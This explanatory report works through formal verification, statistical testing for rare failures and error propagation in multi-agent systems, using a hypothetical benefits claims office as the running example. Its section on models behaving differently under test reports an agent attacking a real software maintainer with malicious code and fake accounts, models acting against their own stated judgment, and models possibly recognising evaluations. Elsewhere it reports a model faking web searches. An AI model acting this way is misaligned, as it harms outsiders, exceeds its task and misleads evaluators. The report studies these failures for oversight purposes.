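Methods like that one already work well. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet an NP-complete problem they can't solve unless they look for one.

### What current tools can prove

Most solvers for neural networks take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. If that range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

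Suppose x is the percentage error in someone's income, between −1 and 1, and a network computes 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), granting the claim if the result is positive. Each ReLU unit can output anything from 0 to 1. The solver first considers the units separately, which allows a result as low as −0.5 and so doesn't prove that the claim is always granted. It then treats positive and negative errors as two cases. In each case one of the units outputs zero, so the result is at least 0.5 and the claim is granted whatever the error. In a bigger network, every unit that can be either on or off may require another split, and 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. A good solver avoids nearly all of them by computing tight ranges early.

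An annual competition tests this approach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

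| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety checks for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
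| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to any pixels don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to any pixels don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks each have five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first verified them, each question about a network's behavior took from seconds to days to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

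A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a solver can prove its properties. The solver proved every property of an image classifier with 138 million parameters but left more than a third undecided for transformers less than a thousandth as large. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The range of inputs a proof must cover also matters. Each proof for the large classifier covers only small changes to one picture, so each new picture needs a new proof. The controllers' proofs cover every state within the bounds, which is closer to what an approver wants, but those networks are tiny, with at most six inputs.

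Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. In one of the competition's sets of image classifiers, a network trained to withstand very small pixel changes labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the solver could prove 66% both correct and stable. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. An office that demands strong guarantees may get a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary claims.

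The 2026 competition also introduced a format that makes it easier to pose questions comparing two runs of the same network, as the office's gender question requires. An early set of 50 such questions tested whether the collision-avoidance networks were monotonic, meaning that raising an input only ever moves the output in one direction. The leading tools found counterexamples to all 50.

Solvers can be wrong. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results in the main track, while the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any competitor. That might be a real advance, but ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every solver to output its proof so that a separate program can check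 it. Many solvers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so the proofs don't quite match the running system.

These tools are becoming easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came close to the winner's score with no incorrect results in the main track, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An office can download several of the tools, so deciding what to prove is likely to be the harder part of the job.

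### Why language models mostly escape

In one of the competition's text benchmarks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To represent different wordings of the same sentence, the designers generated misspellings and rephrasings of it and drew the smallest box containing all of their lists. The solver has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, or find a counterexample. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

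These proofs apply only to the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not to the language model that produces the numbers. A rephrasing the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. Some counterexamples may also be lists of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

The claims office's language model poses a more basic problem, because the properties that matter are hard to define mathematically. The office would like to prove that the model won't refuse anyone whose file shows they are eligible. For a tree, "eligible" is a condition on named fields, such as income and savings. For letters, somebody would have to define mathematically which of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts show that a person is eligible. An office with that definition would hardly need the language model, because the definition would already decide the claims. The model's output raises the same problem,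 since nobody has a formula for "misstates the law" or "leaves out something important". People can write down properties such as "the decision never contains this word", but proving them would do little for claimants.

Model size is also an obstacle, though perhaps a less lasting one. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on methods for large GPT models. Even if a solver could handle a model of any size, someone would still have to specify the property to prove.

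The office can avoid part of the problem by using the language model only to read the letters and fill in the ten fields, and leaving the decision to the 100 trees. A solver may then be able to prove that a lower income never turns a grant into a refusal, whatever the fields contain. That proof won't help a claimant whose income the language model has misread, and the office can find out how often that happens only by testing.

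## Testing a language model for rare failures

To test a language model, the claims office runs it on a set of files, has someone check the decisions and counts the wrongful refusals. The office tolerates at most one wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions, so a small test will usually find none, even if the model's true rate is much higher. The number of trials needed is easy to calculate, but the calculation rests on several assumptions that are harder to satisfy.

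### The number of trials

Suppose the model wrongly refuses a claim with probability p. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs a test so long that a model with exactly that failure rate would get through it without a failure at most 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

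This is just over 37 working days of the office's claims. A test of 500 files would be nearly useless, because even a model that fails once in 1,000 decisions would pass it 61% of the time.

If a model fails with a small probability p on each independent trial, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes roughly 3/p trials. This follows from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of trials n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

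A model whose true rate of wrongful refusals is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the office requires, still has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one in 29,956 trials. The office could reduce this risk with a longer test of about 47,400 trials that allows one failure. It has to choose the rule beforehand, because extending a test until the result looks acceptable undermines the 95% confidence.

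Checking the answers takes most of the time. At 20 minutes a file, 30,000 files would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. But reviewers looking for wrongful refusals need to read only the claims the model refused. If it refuses a quarter of them, that leaves about 7,500 files, which would take one person around a year and a half.

The faulty rule about young carers in the office's decision tree affected one decision in 5,000, and an official could find it by reading the tree for a morning. A language model with the same fault would make about six such refusals in 30,000 trials, so the full test would almost certainly expose it, but would take far more work. If somebody already suspected the fault, a few dozen made-up files about young carers would probably be enough to reveal it.

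### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied similar arithmetic to software that controls aircraft. They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

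Fixing errors as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which researchers removed errors from six programs one by one, and extrapolated the improvement in reliability. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability.

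However, Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. The claims office qualifies because it gets only 800 claims a day and can run the model on many old files at once. It can also tolerate a far higher failure rate than an aircraft can. Twenty wrongful refusals in about 2,000 working hours is one every 100 hours, well within the range Butler and Finelli class as "low reliability".

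The office may have stricter limits for other failures. Suppose it wants the model to reveal a claimant's address to a violent former partner no more than once in ten years, or once in two million decisions. To show this by testing, the office would need about six million trials without this failure, which is as many claims as it decides in thirty years.

### Trials that resemble real claims

A test that finds no failures is evidence only about cases like the ones in the test. The simplest way to make a test realistic is to reuse real cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. A second model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After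 each release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Those tests use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. But for the one model whose rates the researchers predicted before looking at the outcome, the method was no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

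Its worst error for that model was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the test software and the live system. The claims office could make the same mistake by testing the model on clean text when the live system sends it scanned letters.

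Williams and colleagues also had to leave out conversations with file attachments, and almost every claim has attachments. Old files can cause another problem, because an appeal letter or decision code left in one could reveal the right result to the model during the test, and a new claim will have neither when it arrives.

### Failures that cluster

The formula assumes independent trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are especially likely to produce a failure. This doesn't affect the calculation if the office draws 30,000 different claims at random, but it can make a test that reuses the same claims unreliable.

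Suppose one claim in 1,000 describes income in a way that the model misreads, and the model wrongly refuses a tenth of these claims, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the office runs 30,000 different claims once each, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it saves effort by running 300 claims 100 times each, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 is of this kind, so the model will probably pass. The second test also has 30,000 trials, but it is closer to a test with 300.

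Claims from a single month can be too similar for the same reason, for example if a large employer has just closed. The office would do better to sample from the whole year.

Clustering also affects who bears the harm. In this example, the office's average failure rate is at its limit, but people who describe their income in one particular way face a one-in-ten chance of a wrongful refusal. The office needs a separate sample to check a group like this. Three hundred trials from the group without a failure would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

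### Changes to the model and mistakes by the grader

A test result applies to one version of the model with one set of instructions. If the supplier updates the model, or the office rewrites the instructions after a failure, the count of clean trials should start again, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. The old result is still some evidence of how the changed system will behave, since many of the misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues measured changed little between models.

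Rates of misbehaviour can also drift while a model is in use. For the typical type, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within a single release than between successive releases. Changes to the model's standing instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this. An office can ask its supplier to keep the version fixed, but the claims can still change, so it also needs to monitor the model in use.

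The person or program that grades the decisions makes mistakes too. If the grader misses one in five wrongful refusals at random, the office needs about 37,400 clean trials instead of 29,956. If the grader always misses a certain kind, such as a well-written refusal that ignores a document, no number of trials will reveal it. The office can test the grader by mixing 60 known wrongful refusals into the decisions to be graded. If the grader catches all 60, the 3/n shortcut gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of wrongful refusals of those kinds.

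AI graders make large tests affordable, but when real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A grader that flags one in 1,000 correct refusals as wrongful would raise seven or eight false alarms in 7,500 refusals. A model at the office's limit would make only about three wrongful refusals in the same test. A person therefore has to recheck every flagged case.

### Models that behave differently under test

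Test results can also be misleading if a model responds to signs that it is being tested. A serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led to some of the most detailed evidence on this.

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer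 to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

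With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers asked a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. An approver should therefore be wary of testing a model by asking what it would do.

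The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's written reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
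| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, look far safer than Mythos 5. But they were also much more likely to mention in their reasoning that the task might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour, because the models may have become better at recognising such tests. GPT-5.5's clean record is also weak evidence of safety. It mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might behave differently where an attack is easier.

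Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might have been more careful if it had treated them as real. Its attacks still broke its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling him simulated.

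These experiments involved only cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show that a model would decide benefit claims differently under test. The office can still reduce that risk easily by making its tests look like ordinary work. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a model and asked whether each came from a test. The model correctly identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones. It recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. A claims office should therefore send its test files through the live software in the usual format, and avoid names like "Test Claimant".

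### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. They estimate the probability that a query will produce a failure, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it did. If the model would wrongly refuse a particular claim in 1 in 100 runs, that claim has an elicitation probability of 1%, even if a single run went well.

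Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the pattern to larger numbers. Here is how this might look for the claims office, with made-up figures:

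| Riskiest claim in | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the model wrongly refuses it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

After testing 1,000 claims and finding none with more than about a 1% chance of going wrong, the office would still have a warning that some claims in a year's work will be much riskier.

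Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of extending the pattern of the riskiest ones. The new method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, seek power or avoid being switched off.

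A factor of ten is a wide margin for an office that tolerates 20 wrongful refusals a year and would be alarmed by 200. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment were typically off by a factor of about 20, even when based on 1,000 queries. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries that happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the queries change, or check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. Because of these limits, the method is better suited to warning an office about a model than to approving the model for use.

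Repeated testing can also be expensive, because detecting an output with a 0.1% chance takes thousands of runs of the same claim. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of a specific output directly from the model's word probabilities. The office could calculate the probability of "refuse" in a similar way if its supplier provides those word probabilities and the model answers without reasoning at length first.

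Other researchers make failures more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal workings to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. If a particular harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. But each estimate is for one query, and an office that rents a model usually can't alter its internal workings.

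*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, behaviour that first appears after four rounds has a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

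A test that replays ordinary cases can't reliably find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would appear is just under 10%.

### Predictable totals and unpredictable cases

If the claims office's model has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it will wrongly refuse between 12 and 29 of the year's 200,000 claimants in about 19 years out of 20. A supervisor can therefore predict the yearly total quite well, but can predict almost nothing about which claimants will be affected.

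Language models in general show the same contrast. Their overall ability has risen fairly steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Yet Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that larger models' errors were a poor match for people's expectations of difficulty. The models could solve hard problems but fail on some that people considered easy, so a supervisor couldn't assume that their simple claims were correct.

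That study tested models that are now several generations old, and researchers have since made progress on predicting individual errors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each task on 18 scales. A program trained on these ratings predicts with high accuracy whether a model will succeed on a task, including tasks from benchmarks that were not used to train the program. Systematic ratings of a task may therefore be a better guide to errors than people's intuitions about its difficulty.

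*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts errors before the model writes anything, using the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the input. A claimant's unusual phrase could therefore serve as a warning. The method gave useful signals on five benchmarks, particularly those with idioms and metaphors. For larger models, it worked considerably better when it focused on the relevant part of the text. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) trains error predictors on one kind of text and applies them to others, which would suit an office with few known errors of its own to train on.

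An error predictor could help the office even if it is far from perfect. Suppose it flags 5% of claims and these include 80% of the wrongful refusals. Reviewers would read 40 claims a day instead of 800 and would see 16 of the year's 20 wrongful refusals. But 80% may be optimistic, because the predictor would have only about 20 errors a year to learn from, while benchmarks contain many. Reviewing would also be tedious, because only one in every 625 flagged claims would be a wrongful refusal, or about one every three weeks.

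## How errors build up over many steps and several agents

A language model that reads a file and writes a decision produces one output per claim. The claims office's agent searches registers, requests documents, reads them, applies the rules and sends a letter, and it can go wrong at each step. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps and each step has a 99% chance of going right. If the steps are independent and all of them have to be right, the chance of handling the claim correctly is

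0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Five agents that take 20 steps each have to get all 100 steps right. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or only about 37%. At that rate, the office would mishandle around 500 of its 800 claims a day.

This calculation leaves out repair. An agent can try again when the result of an action looks wrong. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agents catch and repair, and n the number of steps, the chance of finishing with no lasting error is

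(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e) and 90% of errors are corrected (r), only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

The formula still treats the error rate as constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so that they could fail only in carrying it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, so an agent that has made one error is more prone to others while it tries to recover. Larger models had the same weakness, though reasoning before answering reduced it.

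The same paper points out that small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs its errors has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps.

### How often agents repair their own errors

A repair rate of nine in ten is optimistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs, and marked where each error began and whether the agent later corrected it without help. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

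The share ranged from 46% to 66% across three models on the same desktop tasks. It was 33% on the web tasks, but those used a different model and no screenshots, so the type of task may not be the reason for the lower share. Small models seem to do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model later repaired about 19% of its faulty steps.

Here is what these shares would mean for 100 steps, if each step still had a 1% chance of error:

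| Share of errors repaired | Where the share comes from | Chance of no lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | The simple product | 37% |
| 19% | Small model in *ReflectPO* | 44% |
| 52% | All agents in Duan and colleagues | 62% |
| 90% | Assumption | 90% |
| 99.99% | Needed for one lasting error in 10,000 claims | 99.99% |

The last row is stricter than the office's real requirement, because many lasting errors, such as a misspelt street name, don't lead to a wrongful refusal.

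A single repair rate also hides a big difference between kinds of error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 619 failed runs by six models on long computer tasks, most of which involved several programs. In one run, the agent skipped seven real billing records at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Slips such as clicking the wrong button caused 19% of the failures. The rest came mostly from misreading something, planning badly or stopping at the wrong time, and they produced no error message. These errors typically stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step.

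Hu and colleagues then restored the computer to its state just after the error, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 completed the task in 21.7% of these restarts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. No model recovered when the error was 25 steps back. The agents could see only the 20 latest screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the evidence of the error. Telling an agent that it had made an error helped only about a third as much as also telling it where the error was.

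These recovery rates are lower than Duan and colleagues' partly because Hu and colleagues started from failed runs, which excludes tasks where an agent recovered on its own. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch, and its recovery rate is based on only 69 restarts. The two studies are compatible if agents are fairly good at fixing visible slips but poor at fixing misunderstandings. For example, an agent that types a name into the wrong box will probably get an error message, but if it reads a weekly wage as a monthly one, every later screen will look normal.

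Asking an agent to check its own work is not a reliable fix. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves without outside feedback don't reliably become more accurate and can become less accurate. In one comparison it cites, the weakest of three models corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the few errors a strong model makes are likely to be the hard ones. The models were old, but this explanation may still hold.

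Another approach is to make errors reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved copies of both the agent's working text and its computer environment, so that the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. The claims office could do the same for every step before the agent sends a letter or makes a payment, since restoring a saved copy can't undo either of those.

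### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent handles 90% of test claims correctly. If it has a 90% chance of getting each claim right and the office runs every claim five times, the agent will be right at least once on almost all of them but right all five times on only 59%. If it instead always succeeds on nine claims in ten and always fails on the rest, both figures will be 90%. The office could then find out which claims the agent fails on and give them to a person. In the first case, the agent still has a 10% chance of failing on a claim it handled correctly before.

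*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, measures this difference. If p is an agent's success rate over repeated runs of one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time and 0.64 for the erratic agent above. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general research and one for airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and had the agents report their confidence in their results.

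Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The score rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, even when the researchers turned off random word choice in models where this was possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

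Recent models did state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in customer service. Most models also handled tool failures well. Many were more sensitive to how a request was worded, which matters to an office whose claimants describe their circumstances differently.

Agents can fail less often even when their consistency score stays flat. The score is independent of accuracy by design, so an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, the same as one with a 90% chance. The office would see far fewer failures with the better agent but would find it no easier to predict which claims would fail. The comparison also covers only two benchmarks, one of them cut to 26 tasks because of errors in the answer key. The newest models in it are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have come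 out since.

### How an error passes from one agent to the next

With five agents, one agent's mistake can become another's input. For example, a claimant might write that she has savings above the limit and looks after her disabled mother. The intake agent summarises the letter but leaves out the fact that she cares for her mother. The eligibility agent applies the savings rule and refuses the claim, because nothing in the summary suggests that she is a carer. The review agent compares the refusal with the summary, finds that they agree and approves it. Only the intake agent has made a mistake, but none of the others corrects it.

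The mistake gets through because the agents hand over work as free text. A form with a box for "carer" would at least have shown that the box was empty, but a summary can read well with a fact missing. Nobody compares the result with the original letter, and each agent assumes that what it receives is correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

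Repetition can make a false statement more persuasive. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. The error spread one agent at a time in a chain, but in a network an agent may receive it from several others. If each message independently has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one of three messages does so is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, even though all three repeat a single source.

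### A planner, an executor and a critic

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tracked errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general reasoning. Because the right answers were known, Barrak could see at which stage each error was introduced or corrected.

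Barrak compared simple chains, which passed along only the question and the current answer, with chains that had defined roles and a structured handoff. The structured chains were usually more accurate. The biggest gain was on programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three Claude agents rose from 61% to 98%. A few combinations lost up to 2.3 percentage points.

Most of these gains seem to come from how the first agent was prompted in the structured version, although Barrak credits the handoff. Claude answered 54% of the programming questions correctly on its own with the ordinary instructions, and 96% as the planner, before it had handed anything off.

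In general reasoning, the executor and critic were useful when the planner was weak but almost useless when it was strong. When GPT-4o was the planner, it gave 213 wrong answers in 526 attempts, and only 84 were still wrong at the end. When Gemini was the planner, it gave 58 wrong answers in 789 attempts, and 57 were wrong at the end. As a critic, Claude turned wrong answers into right ones in 3.0% of cases, but it also turned right answers into wrong ones in 1.9%.

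The best chain was only about one percentage point more accurate than Gemini alone on two of the three question sets, and no better on the third. Structured chains cost about two to three times as much as single models and could take eight to ten times as long. These models are old, and chains have little chance to lose information on multiple-choice questions, so they might help or hurt accuracy more on longer tasks.

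### The kinds of failure in records of agent teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more open-ended work. They collected over 1,600 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts annotated about 150 of them, and a language model labelled most of the others. They list 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group comes from the system's design, such as when an agent ignores its task description or repeats a step it has finished. The second arises between agents, such as when one disregards another's input or goes ahead without asking about something unclear. The third is weak checking of the result. Adding a check against the task's overall objective raised success by 15.6%.

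The agents in that study ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its figures for how often each failure occurs are probably out of date, but its list of failures is less dated. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to three newer models and found that incorrect checking best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they are a poor warning sign.

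The list also depends on how people build the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different parties and keep their own records. Several of the 14 failure modes can't occur in that setup because they require a shared conversation. New ones also appear, such as an agent never finding out that another agent could have done the job.

An office can learn the main kinds of failure from a fairly small number of examples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 17 broad categories and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broad categories and about four fifths of the specific types, but finding nearly all the types took 2,000 runs. The rarest types included misreading a tool's output, which is an important failure for a benefits office to know about.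 A well-run office with 20 wrongful refusals a year would need two and a half years to collect 50 examples, so it has to provoke failures in tests.

### Where more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

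| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
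| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent agents doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails on more than half the tasks. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the average success rates in the table imply an even lower ratio for teams whose agents communicate. When the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

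Error rates still depended on how the agents were arranged. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. A coordinator was especially good at preventing agents from overlooking facts already established, the mistake in the carer example. The hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments.

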